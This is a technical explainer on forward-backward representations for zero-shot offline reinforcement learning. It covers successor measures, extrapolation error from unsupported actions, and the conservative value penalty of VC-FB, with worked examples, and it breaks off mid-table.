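# Unsupported actions in forward-backward zero-shot reinforcement learning, and the value and measure penalties meant to prevent them

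## How do forward-backward representations solve tasks they were never trained on?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from a numerical reward. An ordinary agent learns one task and must be retrained for a new one. Forward-backward (FB) representations are an attempt to avoid this retraining. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) introduced a pair of functions trained on how an environment behaves, without any reward, and showed how to derive from them a policy for any reward specified later. FB does well with large and varied data, but on small or narrow data it tends to prefer actions that the data never shows. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2024) proposed two penalties against this, one on the values that FB predicts and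 one on the future states that it predicts.

### States, policies and values

At each step, the environment is in some state s, and the agent takes an action a. For a simulated two-legged walker, a common test case, the state is a list of 24 numbers giving the positions and velocities of the joints, and the action is a list of 6 numbers. The environment then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A reward function r assigns a number to each state. A task is just a reward function, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) states explicitly.

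A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less: a reward that arrives t steps later shrinks by a factor of γᵗ. The action value Q is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts in s, takes a, and follows π from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[ r(s₁) + γ r(s₂) + γ² r(s₃) + … ]

Most of the theory below relies on the fact that a policy is optimal if, in every state, it takes the action with the highest Q under that same policy.

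Most agents learn by trial and error, which Jeen says could hurt someone or wreck expensive equipment in health care, industrial control and driving. In the offline setting, the agent instead learns from a fixed dataset of transitions (s, a, s′) recorded from another controller. The transitions considered here also carry no rewards, because nobody has chosen the task yet.

Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, give the usual definition of the problem. The agent first computes a compact summary of the environment from reward-free transitions. Given a reward function, it must then use the summary to return a good policy at once, by elementary computation, with no further learning or planning. One impractical solution, they point out, is to list every possible reward function up to some precision and learn a policy for each. A practical method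 has to exploit what the tasks have in common. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, divide zero-shot methods into direct methods, which learn a single map from rewards to values, and compositional methods, which learn an intermediate quantity and combine it with the reward at test time. By that definition FB is compositional, and its intermediate quantity is the successor measure.

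### The successor measure

The idea is to separate where the agent will go from what the places are worth. Peter Dayan introduced it for finite environments in 1993 under the name successor representation, and Blier, Tallec and Ollivier extended it to continuous ones in 2021. The successor measure M of a set of states X is the discounted time that the agent will spend in X after taking action a in state s and following π thereafter:

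M^π(s, a, X) = Σ γᵗ Pr(s_{t+1} ∈ X | s, a, π), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

A three-state environment from the experiments in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) makes a good exercise. From s₀, action a₀ keeps the agent in s₀, a₁ takes it to s₁, and a₂ takes it to s₂. Once in s₁ or s₂, the agent stays there. Suppose γ is 0.98 and the policy always takes a₁ in s₀.

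If the agent starts with a₁, it is in s₁ at every later step, so its discounted time there is 1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + … = 50. If it starts with a₂, its discounted time in s₂ is also 50. If it starts with a₀, it spends one step in s₀, which counts as 1, and then the policy moves it to s₁, where its discounted time is 0.98 + 0.98² + … = 49.

| First action in s₀ | Time in s₀ | Time in s₁ | Time in s₂ | Total |
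|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 1 | 49 | 0 | 50 |
| a₁ | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| a₂ | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The equal totals are no accident of the example. At every step the agent is certain to be in some state, so if X is the whole state space each probability in the formula equals 1, and the sum is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). That is 50 at γ = 0.98, and 100 at the γ = 0.99 that Touati and colleagues use for their maze. The total is the same for every action, every policy and every environment. An action can move future time from one state to another, but it cannot create or destroy any. (Conventions vary a little. Zheng and colleagues multiply M by 1−γ so that the total is 1, and Touati and Ollivier start counting at the current state and action instead of at the next state.)

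To get a value, multiply the time in each state by the reward there and add up:

Q(s, a) = Σ M^π(s, a, s′) r(s′), summed over s′

With a reward of 1 in s₁ and nothing elsewhere, the values of a₀, a₁ and a₂ are 49, 50 and 0, and heading for s₁ is the right policy. If the reward is instead 1 in s₁ and 3 in s₂, the same table gives 49, 50 and 150, so the policy is taking the wrong action. A better policy goes to s₂, and under that policy the first row of the table changes to 1, 0 and 49, which makes a₀ worth 147. The environment's dynamics are the same, but M has changed because it depends on the policy as well as the environment. To be ready for any reward, an agent therefore needs the successor measures of a whole family of policies, including the best policy for each reward.

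M also obeys a recursion, which is what makes it possible to learn from single recorded steps. The time spent in a state from (s, a) onwards is the chance of landing there on the next step, plus γ times the time spent there afterwards:

M^π = P + γ P_π M^π

where P_π stands for one step of the environment followed by the policy's choice of action. The first row of the table is an instance: 1 for the step in s₀, plus 0.98 times the row for a₁, which gives 0.98 × 50 = 49.

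### The factorisation, and why it would give optimal policies

A robot's states are continuous, so no table can hold M, let alone one table per policy. FB replaces the table with two functions. The forward function F takes a state, an action and a task vector z, and returns d numbers. The backward function B takes a state and returns d numbers. Their inner product is meant to approximate M for a family of policies π_z, one for each z:

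M^{π_z}(s, a, ds′) ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′) ρ(ds′)

π_z(s) = the action a that maximises F(s, a, z)ᵀz

Here ρ is the distribution of states in the dataset, so FᵀB is a ratio: the discounted time that the agent will spend around s′, relative to how common s′ is in the data. A large inner product means that s′ is easy to reach from (s, a) under the policy. Once a reward function r arrives, the agent computes its task vector by averaging over dataset states,

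z_r = E[ r(s) B(s) ]

and then simply runs π_z with z = z_r. For the task of reaching one particular state g the sum has a single term, and z_r is B(g) up to a scale factor, which makes no difference to the best policy.

The three-state environment has an exact solution. Suppose the dataset visits the three states equally often, and let d = 3. Set B(s₀) = (3, 0, 0), B(s₁) = (0, 3, 0) and B(s₂) = (0, 0, 3), and let F(s, a, z) be the row of successor times for (s, a) under π_z. Multiplying FᵀB by ρ = 1/3 then gives M exactly. The test-time rule makes the task vector equal to the reward, z_r = (r(s₀), r(s₁), r(s₂)), so Fᵀz is the sum of successor times weighted by reward, which is the definition of Q. For the reward (0, 1, 3), the three actions in s₀ have Q-values of 147, 50 and 150, so π_z correctly goes to s₂. Realistic environments have too many states to give each one its own coordinate,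 so F and B have to compress. Touati and colleagues use d = 50 in most of their experiments and 100 in the maze.

Touati and Ollivier proved that an exact factorisation yields an optimal policy for every bounded reward, and the argument is short. Take any reward r and any policy π_z in the family. Its value is M summed against r. Put the factorisation in place of M:

Q(s, a) = Σ F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′) ρ(s′) r(s′) = F(s, a, z)ᵀz_r

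F does not depend on s′, so it comes out of the sum, leaving the definition of z_r. So far z and z_r are unrelated, since z determines the policy and z_r encodes the reward used to evaluate it. Setting z = z_r makes the policy's value F(s, a, z_r)ᵀz_r, which is the expression this policy maximises when it chooses an action. The policy therefore takes the highest-valued action in every state according to its own Q, so by the fact noted earlier it is optimal for r, even though r was not specified in advance.

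A trained model is never exact, and Touati and Ollivier bound how far its policy can fall short of the optimum. If, for every starting state and action, the error in FᵀB is at most ε on average over the dataset's states and actions, the shortfall is at most 3ε/(1−γ) times the largest reward. At γ = 0.98 that factor is 150ε, which is a loose guarantee. The error condition must also hold for starting actions that are missing from the dataset, where no recorded outcome can help reduce the error.

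The size of d matters too. A vector of d numbers cannot carry everything about an arbitrary reward function, and whatever part of the reward is uncorrelated with B counts as zero. For finite d, Touati and colleagues note, FB is exactly optimal only for rewards that are linear combinations of the components of B. In the experiments of 2021 the symptom was a local blurring of rewards, while long-range behaviour survived. (Zheng and colleagues doubt that exact FB representations exist at all outside small finite environments.)

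Successor features are an older method that works much like FB. The method starts with a feature map φ that turns each state into d numbers, and learns ψ(s, a, z), the expected discounted sum of future features under π_z. The policy maximises ψᵀz, and at test time a linear regression of the reward on φ gives z. The resulting policy is optimal for rewards that are linear in φ, so performance depends on φ, which has to be chosen separately. Touati and colleagues tried ten ways of choosing it. Only the eigenfunctions of a graph Laplacian, which are smooth functions computed from the transitions between states, did consistently well. Plain coordinates failed in the maze, even though they describe its states accurately. FB needs no separate choice of features, because it learns F and B together from one criterion. F then equals the successor features of a linearly rescaled B.

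### Training F, B and the actor

Nobody can show the networks the true M, so training relies on the recursion. Touati and colleagues take the two sides of M = P + γP_πM, put FᵀBρ in place of M, and minimise the squared difference. After some algebra the loss is, up to a constant,

L(F, B) = E[ ( F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s₊) − γ F̄(s′, π_z(s′), z)ᵀB̄(s₊) )² ] − 2 E[ F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′) ]

In this formula, (s, a, s′) is a recorded transition, s₊ is another state drawn independently from the dataset, and z is a random task vector. The bars mark target networks, which are copies of F and B whose parameters are slow moving averages of the parameters being trained.

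The squared term compares two predictions of the time to be spent at s₊: one made from (s, a), the other made one step later and discounted. The later prediction is a bootstrapped target, since it contains the model's own estimate for the next state and the next action. That next action is the one the current policy prefers in s′, whatever the dataset recorded there. Left alone, the squared term would be content with F and B equal to zero everywhere. The last term rules this out by bringing in the one hard fact in the transition, that the agent went from s to s′. It lowers the loss whenever FᵀB rises at the state that really came next, and the square keeps the rise in check. For a fixed target the two balance when

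F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s₊) = P(s₊ | s, a)/ρ(s₊) + γ × (the target's average prediction for s₊)

which is the recursion for M divided by ρ. The ratio P/ρ is unknown, but nobody has to compute it, because averaging it over states drawn from ρ amounts to averaging over the next states that the dataset contains. Every transition arrives somewhere, so every transition teaches the model something, which is a considerable advantage over waiting for a rare reward.

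Touati and colleagues add two smaller losses. The main loss depends only on the product FᵀB, so F could grow while B shrinks. An orthonormalisation loss prevents this by pushing the average of B(s)B(s)ᵀ towards the identity matrix. The second loss concentrates accuracy on Fᵀz, the one direction of F that the policy uses, and they report that it makes a modest difference.

With only a few discrete actions, the agent can compute Fᵀz for each and pick the action with the largest value. Continuous joint torques have too many possible values for this, so Touati and colleagues train a third network, the actor π(s, z), by gradient ascent on F(s, π(s, z), z)ᵀz. The actor learns to output the action with the highest current Fᵀz for the task. To limit the effect of errors in F, they borrow two techniques from TD3, a standard single-task algorithm. They train two forward networks and use the smaller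 prediction, and they add a little random noise to the actor's actions so that a narrow spike in F has less influence.

Half of the task vectors used in training are drawn uniformly from the sphere of radius √d, which makes each component about 1 in size. For the other half, Touati and colleagues draw a state s from the dataset and set z = B(s), the task vector for reaching that state. B's network scales its output to length √d, so these vectors lie on the same sphere, but they cluster in the directions B gives to the dataset's states. Drawing z uses up no data, and one recorded transition can be used to train for any number of tasks. Jeen and colleagues sample z the same way, and add that the policy is approximately optimal for a test task only if the task's vector falls within the distribution sampled in training. At test time, both groups estimate z from up to 10,000 reward-labelled states,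 or set it to B of the goal when they know the goal.

### ExORL, D4RL and the interquartile mean

Most of the evidence on FB comes from ExORL, a collection of offline datasets that Yarats and colleagues released in 2022 for the simulated robots of the DeepMind Control Suite.

| Domain | Numbers in a state | Numbers in an action | What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 24 | 6 | stands, walks, runs or flips on two legs | dense |
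| Cheetah | 17 | 6 | walks or runs, forwards or backwards | dense |
| Quadruped | 78 | 12 | stands, moves, rolls or jumps on four legs | dense |
| Maze | 4 | 2 | moves a point mass to a target | sparse |
| Jaco | 55 | 6 | reaches for an object with a robot arm | sparse |

A dense reward gives some signal at every step, while a sparse one gives it only near the goal. ExORL's data comes from agents exploring without a task rather than pursuing one, and each dataset is named after the exploration method that produced it. RND (random network distillation) goes where a learned predictor still makes errors. DIAYN ("diversity is all you need") learns a set of distinct skills. APS (active pretraining with successor features) looks for behaviours whose visited states reveal which behaviour the agent is following. PROTO explores using learned prototype states, and RANDOM picks actions uniformly at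 random. Touati and colleagues used RND, APS and PROTO. Jeen and colleagues used RND, DIAYN and RANDOM, in that order of quality, and mostly cut each dataset from millions of transitions to 100,000. They measured quality by how well offline TD3, trained with the rewards, did on Maze with each dataset, and they concede that this measure is imperfect.

Scores on these control tasks run from 0 to 1,000. An episode lasts 1,000 steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, and the score is the undiscounted sum of those rewards. Q discounts the same rewards, so its true value cannot exceed 50 at γ = 0.98.

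By contrast, the data in D4RL, a benchmark that Fu and colleagues released in 2020, comes mostly from agents pursuing a single task. Jeen and colleagues use two of its robots, Walker2D and HalfCheetah, whose task is to move forward. The "medium" dataset comes from a half-trained agent, "medium-replay" contains everything such an agent did while training to that level, and "medium-expert" is an equal mixture of expert and weaker behaviour. Such data is narrow, and closer to what an existing industrial controller would produce.

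To summarise many runs, Jeen and colleagues use the interquartile mean (IQM), which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. For the scores 0, 100, 200, 300, 400, 500, 600 and 1,000, the IQM is 350 and the ordinary mean is 387.5. A single extreme run changes the IQM much less than the ordinary mean. They train for a million steps with five random seeds, test every 20,000 steps over 10 episodes, and report each method at the checkpoint where its IQM over all tasks was highest. Choosing the checkpoint this way inflates the absolute scores somewhat, since it relies on test scores that someone with only an offline dataset would not have.

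### FB among zero-shot methods in 2025 and 2026

FB's reputation rests largely on a comparison that Touati and colleagues published in 2023. On 13 tasks in four environments, with three datasets and ten seeds, FB reached 81% of the score of offline TD3, which was trained on the same data with each task's rewards. On the RND data alone, FB reached 85%. Successor features with Laplacian eigenfunctions came second with 74%. Touati and colleagues acknowledge that the environments were small and deterministic. The data was also plentiful.

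FB no longer has so clear a lead. Zheng and colleagues call it "a prior state-of-the-art" method. They reimplemented seven methods from scratch because published results on the same benchmarks disagreed. In their tests, FB scored 271 on Cheetah, higher than every older method. On Walker it scored 400, against 619 for intention-conditioned value functions (ICVF), a method that learns values for many possible goals. On Quadruped it came last with 246. Their variant, one-step FB, which models only the policy that collected the data, scored 378 on Cheetah, 379 on Walker and 645 on Quadruped. The paper's abstract gives the variant's average gain over FB as 24%, but the caption of its main results table gives it as 1.4 times. The Quadruped result is hard to reconcile with the 2023 results, in which FB was consistent across environments, and it seems likely that the ranking depends a good deal on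 implementation details.

FB is still a common starting point. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns the transfer of policies from simulation to real robots, uses it as the base algorithm, and *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) presents it as a remedy for the shortcomings of feature-based methods. Proto successor measures, an alternative to the factorisation, drop the assumption of linear rewards but need a discrete codebook of policies, according to *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Other work keeps FB and adds regularisation. One reason, given in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that offline training can introduce extrapolation errors at actions outside the data.

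## Why do they choose actions the data does not support?

The problem starts with the bootstrapped target, which depends on π_z(s′), the next action chosen by the policy. The actor is trained to choose actions that maximise Fᵀz, and as Jeen and colleagues point out, nothing in this maximisation restricts it to recorded actions. The π_z(s′) term still appears in current work, such as the FB loss in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026).

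### An error that no transition corrects

If the dataset contains actions close to π_z(s′) in states close to s′, training on those transitions moves the prediction towards what really happened. Otherwise the prediction is whatever the network outputs for an input far from its training data. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls the resulting mistake extrapolation error.

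In a finite environment, where a table can hold the Q-values, Q-learning from a fixed dataset converges to the optimal values of a different, imaginary environment. There, recorded actions lead to the same next states as in the dataset, with the same frequencies. An unrecorded action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its initial value in the table. If the table starts at 100 everywhere and no true value exceeds 50, the agent will take unrecorded actions wherever it can, because they are optimal in the imaginary environment.

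An agent that collects its own data soon corrects such mistakes. It tries the overrated action, gets a worse result than it predicted, and lowers its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimation can even help such an agent by leading it to places it knows little about. Jeen describes the process as forming "what-if" hypotheses and falsifying them by acting, which an offline agent cannot do.

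An experiment by Fujimoto and colleagues isolates this difference. They trained two agents on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using the single-task algorithm DDPG. Like FB, DDPG trains an actor by gradient ascent on predicted values. The first agent acted and learned for a million steps. The second learned from the first agent's data as it was collected, but never acted. Although the algorithm and the data were the same, the second agent did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable. In another experiment, the offline agent received a million transitions from an expert. It soon began to prefer actions that the expert never took and failed to learn the task.

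*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar et al., 2019) reports the same pattern with a different algorithm, SAC, on expert data from HalfCheetah. The predicted values were large and positive, while the returns were negative. Adding more expert data did not fix this, which suggests that the cause was not overfitting. More expert data mostly repeats the actions already recorded, so it leaves the values of other actions as uncertain as before.

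### From random errors to systematic optimism

Extrapolation errors can also be negative. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives a small example in which an engine has low or high mileage and its owner can keep or replace it. The data contain forty transitions for each combination of mileage and action, except replacement at high mileage, which has none. Fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly fits Q to bootstrapped targets by regression, leaves the missing value at 0 because a small penalty in the regression pulls any coefficient without data to zero. The true value is 4.31. The resulting policy keeps high-mileage engines, and the error also lowers other estimates, such as the value of keeping a low-mileage engine, which is estimated at 3.45 instead of 5.35.

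When there are many candidate actions, though, the policy tends to choose one whose value is overestimated, because it takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose that a state has ten unsupported actions, each with a true value of 10, and that the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 on average, so the highest estimate is on average 10 + 2 × 1.54 = 13.08. Each individual estimate is unbiased, so the bias of 3.08 comes entirely from choosing the largest.

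With only two actions, the best-looking one would appear to be worth 11.1, and with a hundred, 15.0. *An Investigation of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Factorisable Action Spaces* (2024) argues that the expected overestimation also falls as more of the candidate actions appear in the data, because errors are smaller for recorded actions. There are infinitely many continuous actions, but neighbouring ones have similar errors, and if all errors were identical, choosing the maximum would add no bias.

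Bootstrapping then passes the bias back. Suppose that each next state again offers ten unsupported actions with fresh errors. If b is the bias already present in the values, one backup (replacing an estimate by its target) turns it into

0.98 × (b + 3.08)

If the bias b starts at 0, it reaches 3.0 after the first backup, 6.0 after the second and 8.9 after the third. After 20 backups, the bias alone exceeds 50, the highest possible value when reward is capped at 1 per step and γ = 0.98. It settles at 0.98 × 3.08 / 0.02, or about 151. Discounting shrinks the existing errors by only 2% per backup, and each backup adds a new one.

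The example is harsher than FB training in some ways. A real network makes related errors in neighbouring states, some next states have well-supported best actions, and the two techniques borrowed from TD3 (the smaller of two predictions, and noise on the actor's actions) both reduce the bias. The general form of the argument does not depend on these numbers. Kumar and colleagues write ζ_k(s, a) for the total error in Q at iteration k, and δ_k(s, a) for the new error made in fitting that iteration's target, and show that

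ζ_k(s, a) ≤ δ_k(s, a) + γ max_{a′} E[ζ_{k−1}(s′, a′)]

Training directly reduces δ only at recorded state-action pairs, and the maximum over a′ lets errors at unsupported pairs into the backup. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this in a grid world where the goal is in the bottom-left corner but the recorded policy mostly walks to the bottom right. With ordinary backups, large errors spread from the poorly covered cells into the well-covered ones.

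The effect on returns can be drastic even with a handful of actions. Rawat simulated a retailer with 30 units of perishable stock, 20 periods to sell them in, and ten possible prices. After 500 recorded episodes, fitted Q-iteration earned 24.7% of the optimal return, while copying the recorded pricing earned 96.8%. The comparison favors copying because the recorded prices were close to optimal, and Rawat left out the target network to expose the problem. But when Rawat made the recorded prices nearly random, so that the data covered all ten, fitted Q-iteration still earned no more than about 27%, which means missing actions cannot fully explain the low returns.

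### Corrupted targets and bad actions

Unsupported actions cause problems during training and again at deployment, and *SMAC* (2026), a paper on moving from offline to online training, describes the first as leading to the second. During training, an overrated action inflates the targets for recorded actions. The policy then learns to take the overrated action, and the agent takes it at deployment.

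The three-state environment shows why it helps to distinguish the two. The reward is 1 in s₁ and 0 elsewhere, so the optimal policy takes a₁. Suppose the dataset covers everything except action a₂ in s₀, which leads to s₂, where the agent stays permanently, and the network's extrapolated prediction for a₂ is 80 units of discounted time in s₁. This is impossible because the total for any action is 50, but no transition in the dataset would correct it. The policy now prefers a₂ in s₀. Action a₀ keeps the agent in s₀, so its target is one step in s₀ plus 0.98 times the prediction for a₂, which puts 78.4 units in s₁.

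| First action in s₀ | In the data? | Predicted value | True value under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | yes | 78.4 | 49 |
| a₁ | yes | 50 | 50 |
| a₂ | no | 80 | 0 |

At deployment the agent takes a₂ and earns nothing. Forbidding a₂ only at deployment would not help, because the agent would then choose a₀, which now has a higher estimate than a₁, and wait in s₀ forever. The dataset records a₀ correctly, but the estimate for a₀ is wrong because its target included a₂. Removing a₂ from the targets during training would restore the estimate for a₀ to 49 and rank the recorded actions correctly. But the prediction for a₂ would still be 80, so a policy free to choose a₂ would still do so.

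The agent can choose worse actions at deployment even when the targets are not inflated. Suppose the ten unsupported actions from the earlier example, each truly worth 10, are available alongside a recorded action that the model correctly values at 12. The model will value at least one of the ten above 12 about 82% of the time, and the agent will then choose an action worth 2 units less than the recorded one.

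One bad action can also take the agent to states outside the data, where its predictions are even worse. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, shows how these errors accumulate for agents that imitate recorded behaviour. If the agent can leave the familiar states at any of H steps and keeps making mistakes afterwards, the total error can grow with H². For example, an agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance per step of leaving the familiar states, and no way back, will spend on average about 370 steps of a 1,000-step episode outside them. The error grows only with H if the agent can collect data in the states that it reaches itself. The tutorial's bound concerns imitation, but an offline agent trained on values faces the same problem once it leaves the states in the data.

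### What a whole family of tasks adds

Everything so far applies to an agent with one task. FB learns a policy for every task vector z, and each policy has its own preferred action in each state. Data from a controller that walks forward may well contain good actions for walking forward, but it will contain few for walking backward or doing a flip. In offline learning for a single task, whoever collected the data was often pursuing that task or something close to it, but this isn't true for most of the tasks FB has to prepare for.

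Training also evaluates unsupported actions very often. Jeen and colleagues train on batches of 512 transitions for a million steps, so each transition in a dataset of 100,000 is sampled about 5,000 times, each time with a newly drawn task vector. The target uses the action that the current policy prefers in s′ for that vector, but the dataset may not contain any action taken in exactly that state. When Jeen and colleagues cut a dataset of 10 million transitions to 100,000 by uniform sampling, they keep one in a hundred, so the transition that followed a given one is nearly always missing. Support then has to come from similar states in the data. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) similarly remarks, more generally, that scarce data makes unsupported actions more common and networks more prone to extrapolate badly.

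FB's errors enter the successor measure before any reward is specified. A single-task agent learns one value for each state and action, and an error makes that value too high or too low. FB predicts how much time the agent will spend in each future state, so the same error can make an action's value too high for one task and too low for another. Suppose that for every z, the network predicts that a₂ leads to 30 units of time in s₁ and 20 in s₂, when all 50 are actually spent in s₂. FB will overvalue a₂ for a task that rewards s₁ and undervalue it for a task that rewards s₂. The predicted total is still 50, so checking totals would not reveal the error.

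However, the errors that affect the agent's choices depend on the task, because π_z selects the action with the largest Fᵀz and so favours actions whose errors in F point along z. The model predicts the time spent in a future state s₊ from the inner product of F and B(s₊), so on average this selection inflates the predicted time in states whose B points the same way as z. These are broadly the states that the task rewards, so the model in effect predicts that the unsupported action leads to them.

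Finally, all the tasks share B. The main loss adjusts F and B together to fit FᵀB to its target, so a target that one task's unsupported action has corrupted can change B as well as F. B then encodes every reward into a task vector at test time, and it supplies half of the task vectors used in training. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* traces the extrapolation error to the same term, F(s′, π_z(s′), z), and points out that it occurs in the auxiliary loss on Fᵀz too. That loss needs a reward for each task vector, and since the data has none, it estimates one from B as

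B(s′)ᵀ E[BBᵀ]⁻¹ z

Errors in B therefore also become errors in the reward. The paper describes the problem as similar to the one in single-task offline learning, but with more complex behaviour. Its measurements of trained FB models include negative and enormous values of M. It is hard to say how much of the damage comes from errors in B, because the published comparisons of values and returns measure the combined effect of all these sources of error.

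### What happens to FB on small and incomplete data

Jeen and colleagues tested for overestimation directly by training vanilla FB on Maze with datasets of different sizes, using either RND data, which covers the maze well, or RANDOM data, which covers it poorly. They recorded the predicted Q-values during training and then measured the policies' returns on all the Maze tasks. The predicted values rose as the datasets became smaller, and they were higher for RANDOM than for RND. All the agents had low returns, so the higher predictions did not reflect better performance.

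The argument about unsupported actions predicts the trend with dataset size. As Jeen and colleagues note, a larger dataset from the same exploration method is more likely to contain the action π_z(s′), so fewer targets rest on extrapolation. This is compatible with Kumar and colleagues' finding that more data did not help, since their extra data came from an expert repeating the same behavior, while an exploring agent keeps trying new actions. The comparison between RND and RANDOM is weaker evidence, because the RANDOM agent chose its actions uniformly. It tried every kind of action in the states it visited, so its data mainly lacks coverage of states.

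In a second experiment, Jeen and colleagues deleted only the transitions with a leftward tilt from the RND data for the maze, where an action tilts the floor along two axes, each between −1 and 1. The horizontal tilt in the remaining data runs from 0 to 1, so half of the action space has no support in any state. The point mass starts in the upper left, and the agent has to learn separate policies for reaching two goals. The dataset still contains what the agent needs to learn both policies, because both goals can be reached without tilting left.

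Where the mass should move straight down, a horizontal tilt of 0 is best, and the value falls as the tilt increases towards 1. A smooth curve fitted to that range will tend to keep rising as the tilt goes below 0, where there is no data to correct it. The actor follows the slope of Fᵀz, so it could move past 0 into the leftward tilts. Backups would then carry the inflated value to earlier states.

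Vanilla FB could reach neither goal after a million training steps, even in its best attempts. Jeen and colleagues attribute this to overestimated values for the missing actions. VC-FB, which adds a penalty that lowers the predicted values of unsupported actions, reached both goals after the same number of steps on the same data. The dataset was therefore sufficient, and vanilla FB failed because of how it used the data. The maze is an artificial case, since few real controllers avoid exactly half of their actions, but it comes close to isolating the effect of missing actions.

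## How does the value-conservative penalty work?

Value-conservative FB (VC-FB) changes the values that the model predicts and leaves the policy free to choose any action. During training, it lowers the values of the actions that currently look best and raises those of recorded actions, so the policy no longer picks an unsupported action just because no recorded transition corrects its estimated value. The penalty comes from conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline method for single tasks. Jeen and colleagues chose it partly because it requires no additional network. Methods such as advantage weighting need an estimate of each state's value, independent of the action, which FB does not directly provide.

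### Conservative Q-learning and its lower bound

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual training loss:

L_CQL = ½ E[ (Q(s, a) − target)² ] + α ( E_{a∼μ}[Q(s, a)] − E_{a∼data}[Q(s, a)] )

The squared term is ordinary Q-learning with a bootstrapped target. In the penalty, the states come from the dataset, μ is a distribution over actions that favours those with high predicted values, and α sets the strength. If a table holds the Q-values, setting the derivative to zero gives the effect of one update:

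Q(s, a) = target − α ( μ(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1 )

Here π_β is the policy that collected the data. An action loses value if μ chooses it more often than π_β does, and gains value if μ chooses it less often. Suppose the data contains two actions equally often, while μ picks them 90% and 10% of the time. The ratios μ/π_β are 1.8 and 0.2, so the favoured action loses 0.8α and the other gains 0.8α. The average value of a policy that acts like μ falls by 0.9 × 0.8α − 0.1 × 0.8α = 0.64α.

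Kumar and colleagues prove that, when μ equals the policy under evaluation, the policy's average value under CQL's learned Q is at most its true value in every state of the dataset. The values of individual actions can still be too high, like that of the second action in the example. A simpler penalty without the data term keeps every action's learned value at or below its true value, but it underestimates more. Kumar and colleagues consider this stricter bound unnecessary because training mostly uses the policy's average value.

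The guarantee holds for any positive α if the backups are exact. With a finite dataset, the bound holds only with high probability, and α must be large enough to outweigh the sampling error, which shrinks as the data grows. The proof also assumes, for simplicity, that π_β gives every action some probability in every recorded state. An action that never appears in the data has π_β = 0, which makes the ratio infinite. If the values were stored in a table, no squared error would offset the penalty on that action, and its value would fall without limit. The theorem therefore fits rare actions better than absent ones, which are common in small datasets.

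Kumar and colleagues also prove that, with a large enough α, CQL makes the gap between the values of recorded actions and those of the actions μ favours larger than it is under the true values. This matters at least as much for VC-FB as the lower bound does, because the policy chooses actions by how their values rank, and underestimating the values doesn't by itself improve the ranking.

CQL did well in practice, especially on data from mixed sources. On D4RL datasets that combine random and expert behaviour, it scored 92.5 on HalfCheetah, 91.1 on Walker2D and 110.5 on Hopper. An expert scores about 100 on each task. The best scores among the five other methods were 53.0, 2.7 and 11.1. On data from a single policy, the margins were small and another method sometimes scored higher than CQL.

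### Deriving the log-sum-exp

Computing a separate μ for every update would be expensive. Kumar and colleagues instead let μ be the distribution that makes the penalty as large as possible, with a bonus for entropy, H(μ) = −Σ μ(a) log μ(a). Entropy is higher when μ spreads its probability over more actions. For one state, the problem is

maximise Σ μ(a) Q(a) + H(μ), subject to Σ μ(a) = 1

Setting the derivative with respect to each μ(a) to zero, with a multiplier λ for the constraint, gives

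Q(a) − log μ(a) − 1 − λ = 0

so μ(a) is proportional to exp(Q(a)). Write Z for the normalising sum Σ exp(Q(a)). Then log μ(a) = Q(a) − log Z, and the quantity to maximise becomes

Σ μ(a) Q(a) − Σ μ(a) (Q(a) − log Z) = log Z = log Σ exp(Q(a))

This is the log-sum-exp, a smooth version of the maximum. The penalty no longer contains the distribution μ. For each state, it is the log-sum-exp of the values of all actions minus the average value of the recorded actions.

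The main-text equations of Jeen and colleagues subtract the entropy H(μ), while the derivation in their appendix adds it. Only adding it leads to the log-sum-exp. With a minus sign, the best μ would put all its probability on one action, giving the plain maximum. Their code computes a log-sum-exp, so the sign error affects the printed equations but not the algorithm.

### The same penalty for every task vector

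Substituting FB's predicted value F(s, a, z)ᵀz for Q and averaging over sampled task vectors gives the full loss:

L_VC-FB = L_FB + α ( E_{s, z}[ log Σ_a exp( F(s, a, z)ᵀz ) ] − E_{(s, a), z}[ F(s, a, z)ᵀz ] )

L_FB is the main FB loss, and the states and recorded actions come from the dataset. CQL penalises values for one task, whereas VC-FB penalises values for every task vector it draws.

Take one state and one task vector, with predicted values of 10 for the recorded action and 12 and 8 for two unsupported ones. The log-sum-exp is

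log(e¹⁰ + e¹² + e⁸) = 12.14

so the penalty is 12.14 − 10 = 2.14. Its derivative with respect to each value shows where the pressure goes.

| Action | Predicted value | Share of the log-sum-exp | Derivative of the penalty | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 10 | 0.12 | 0.12 − 1 = −0.88 | raised |
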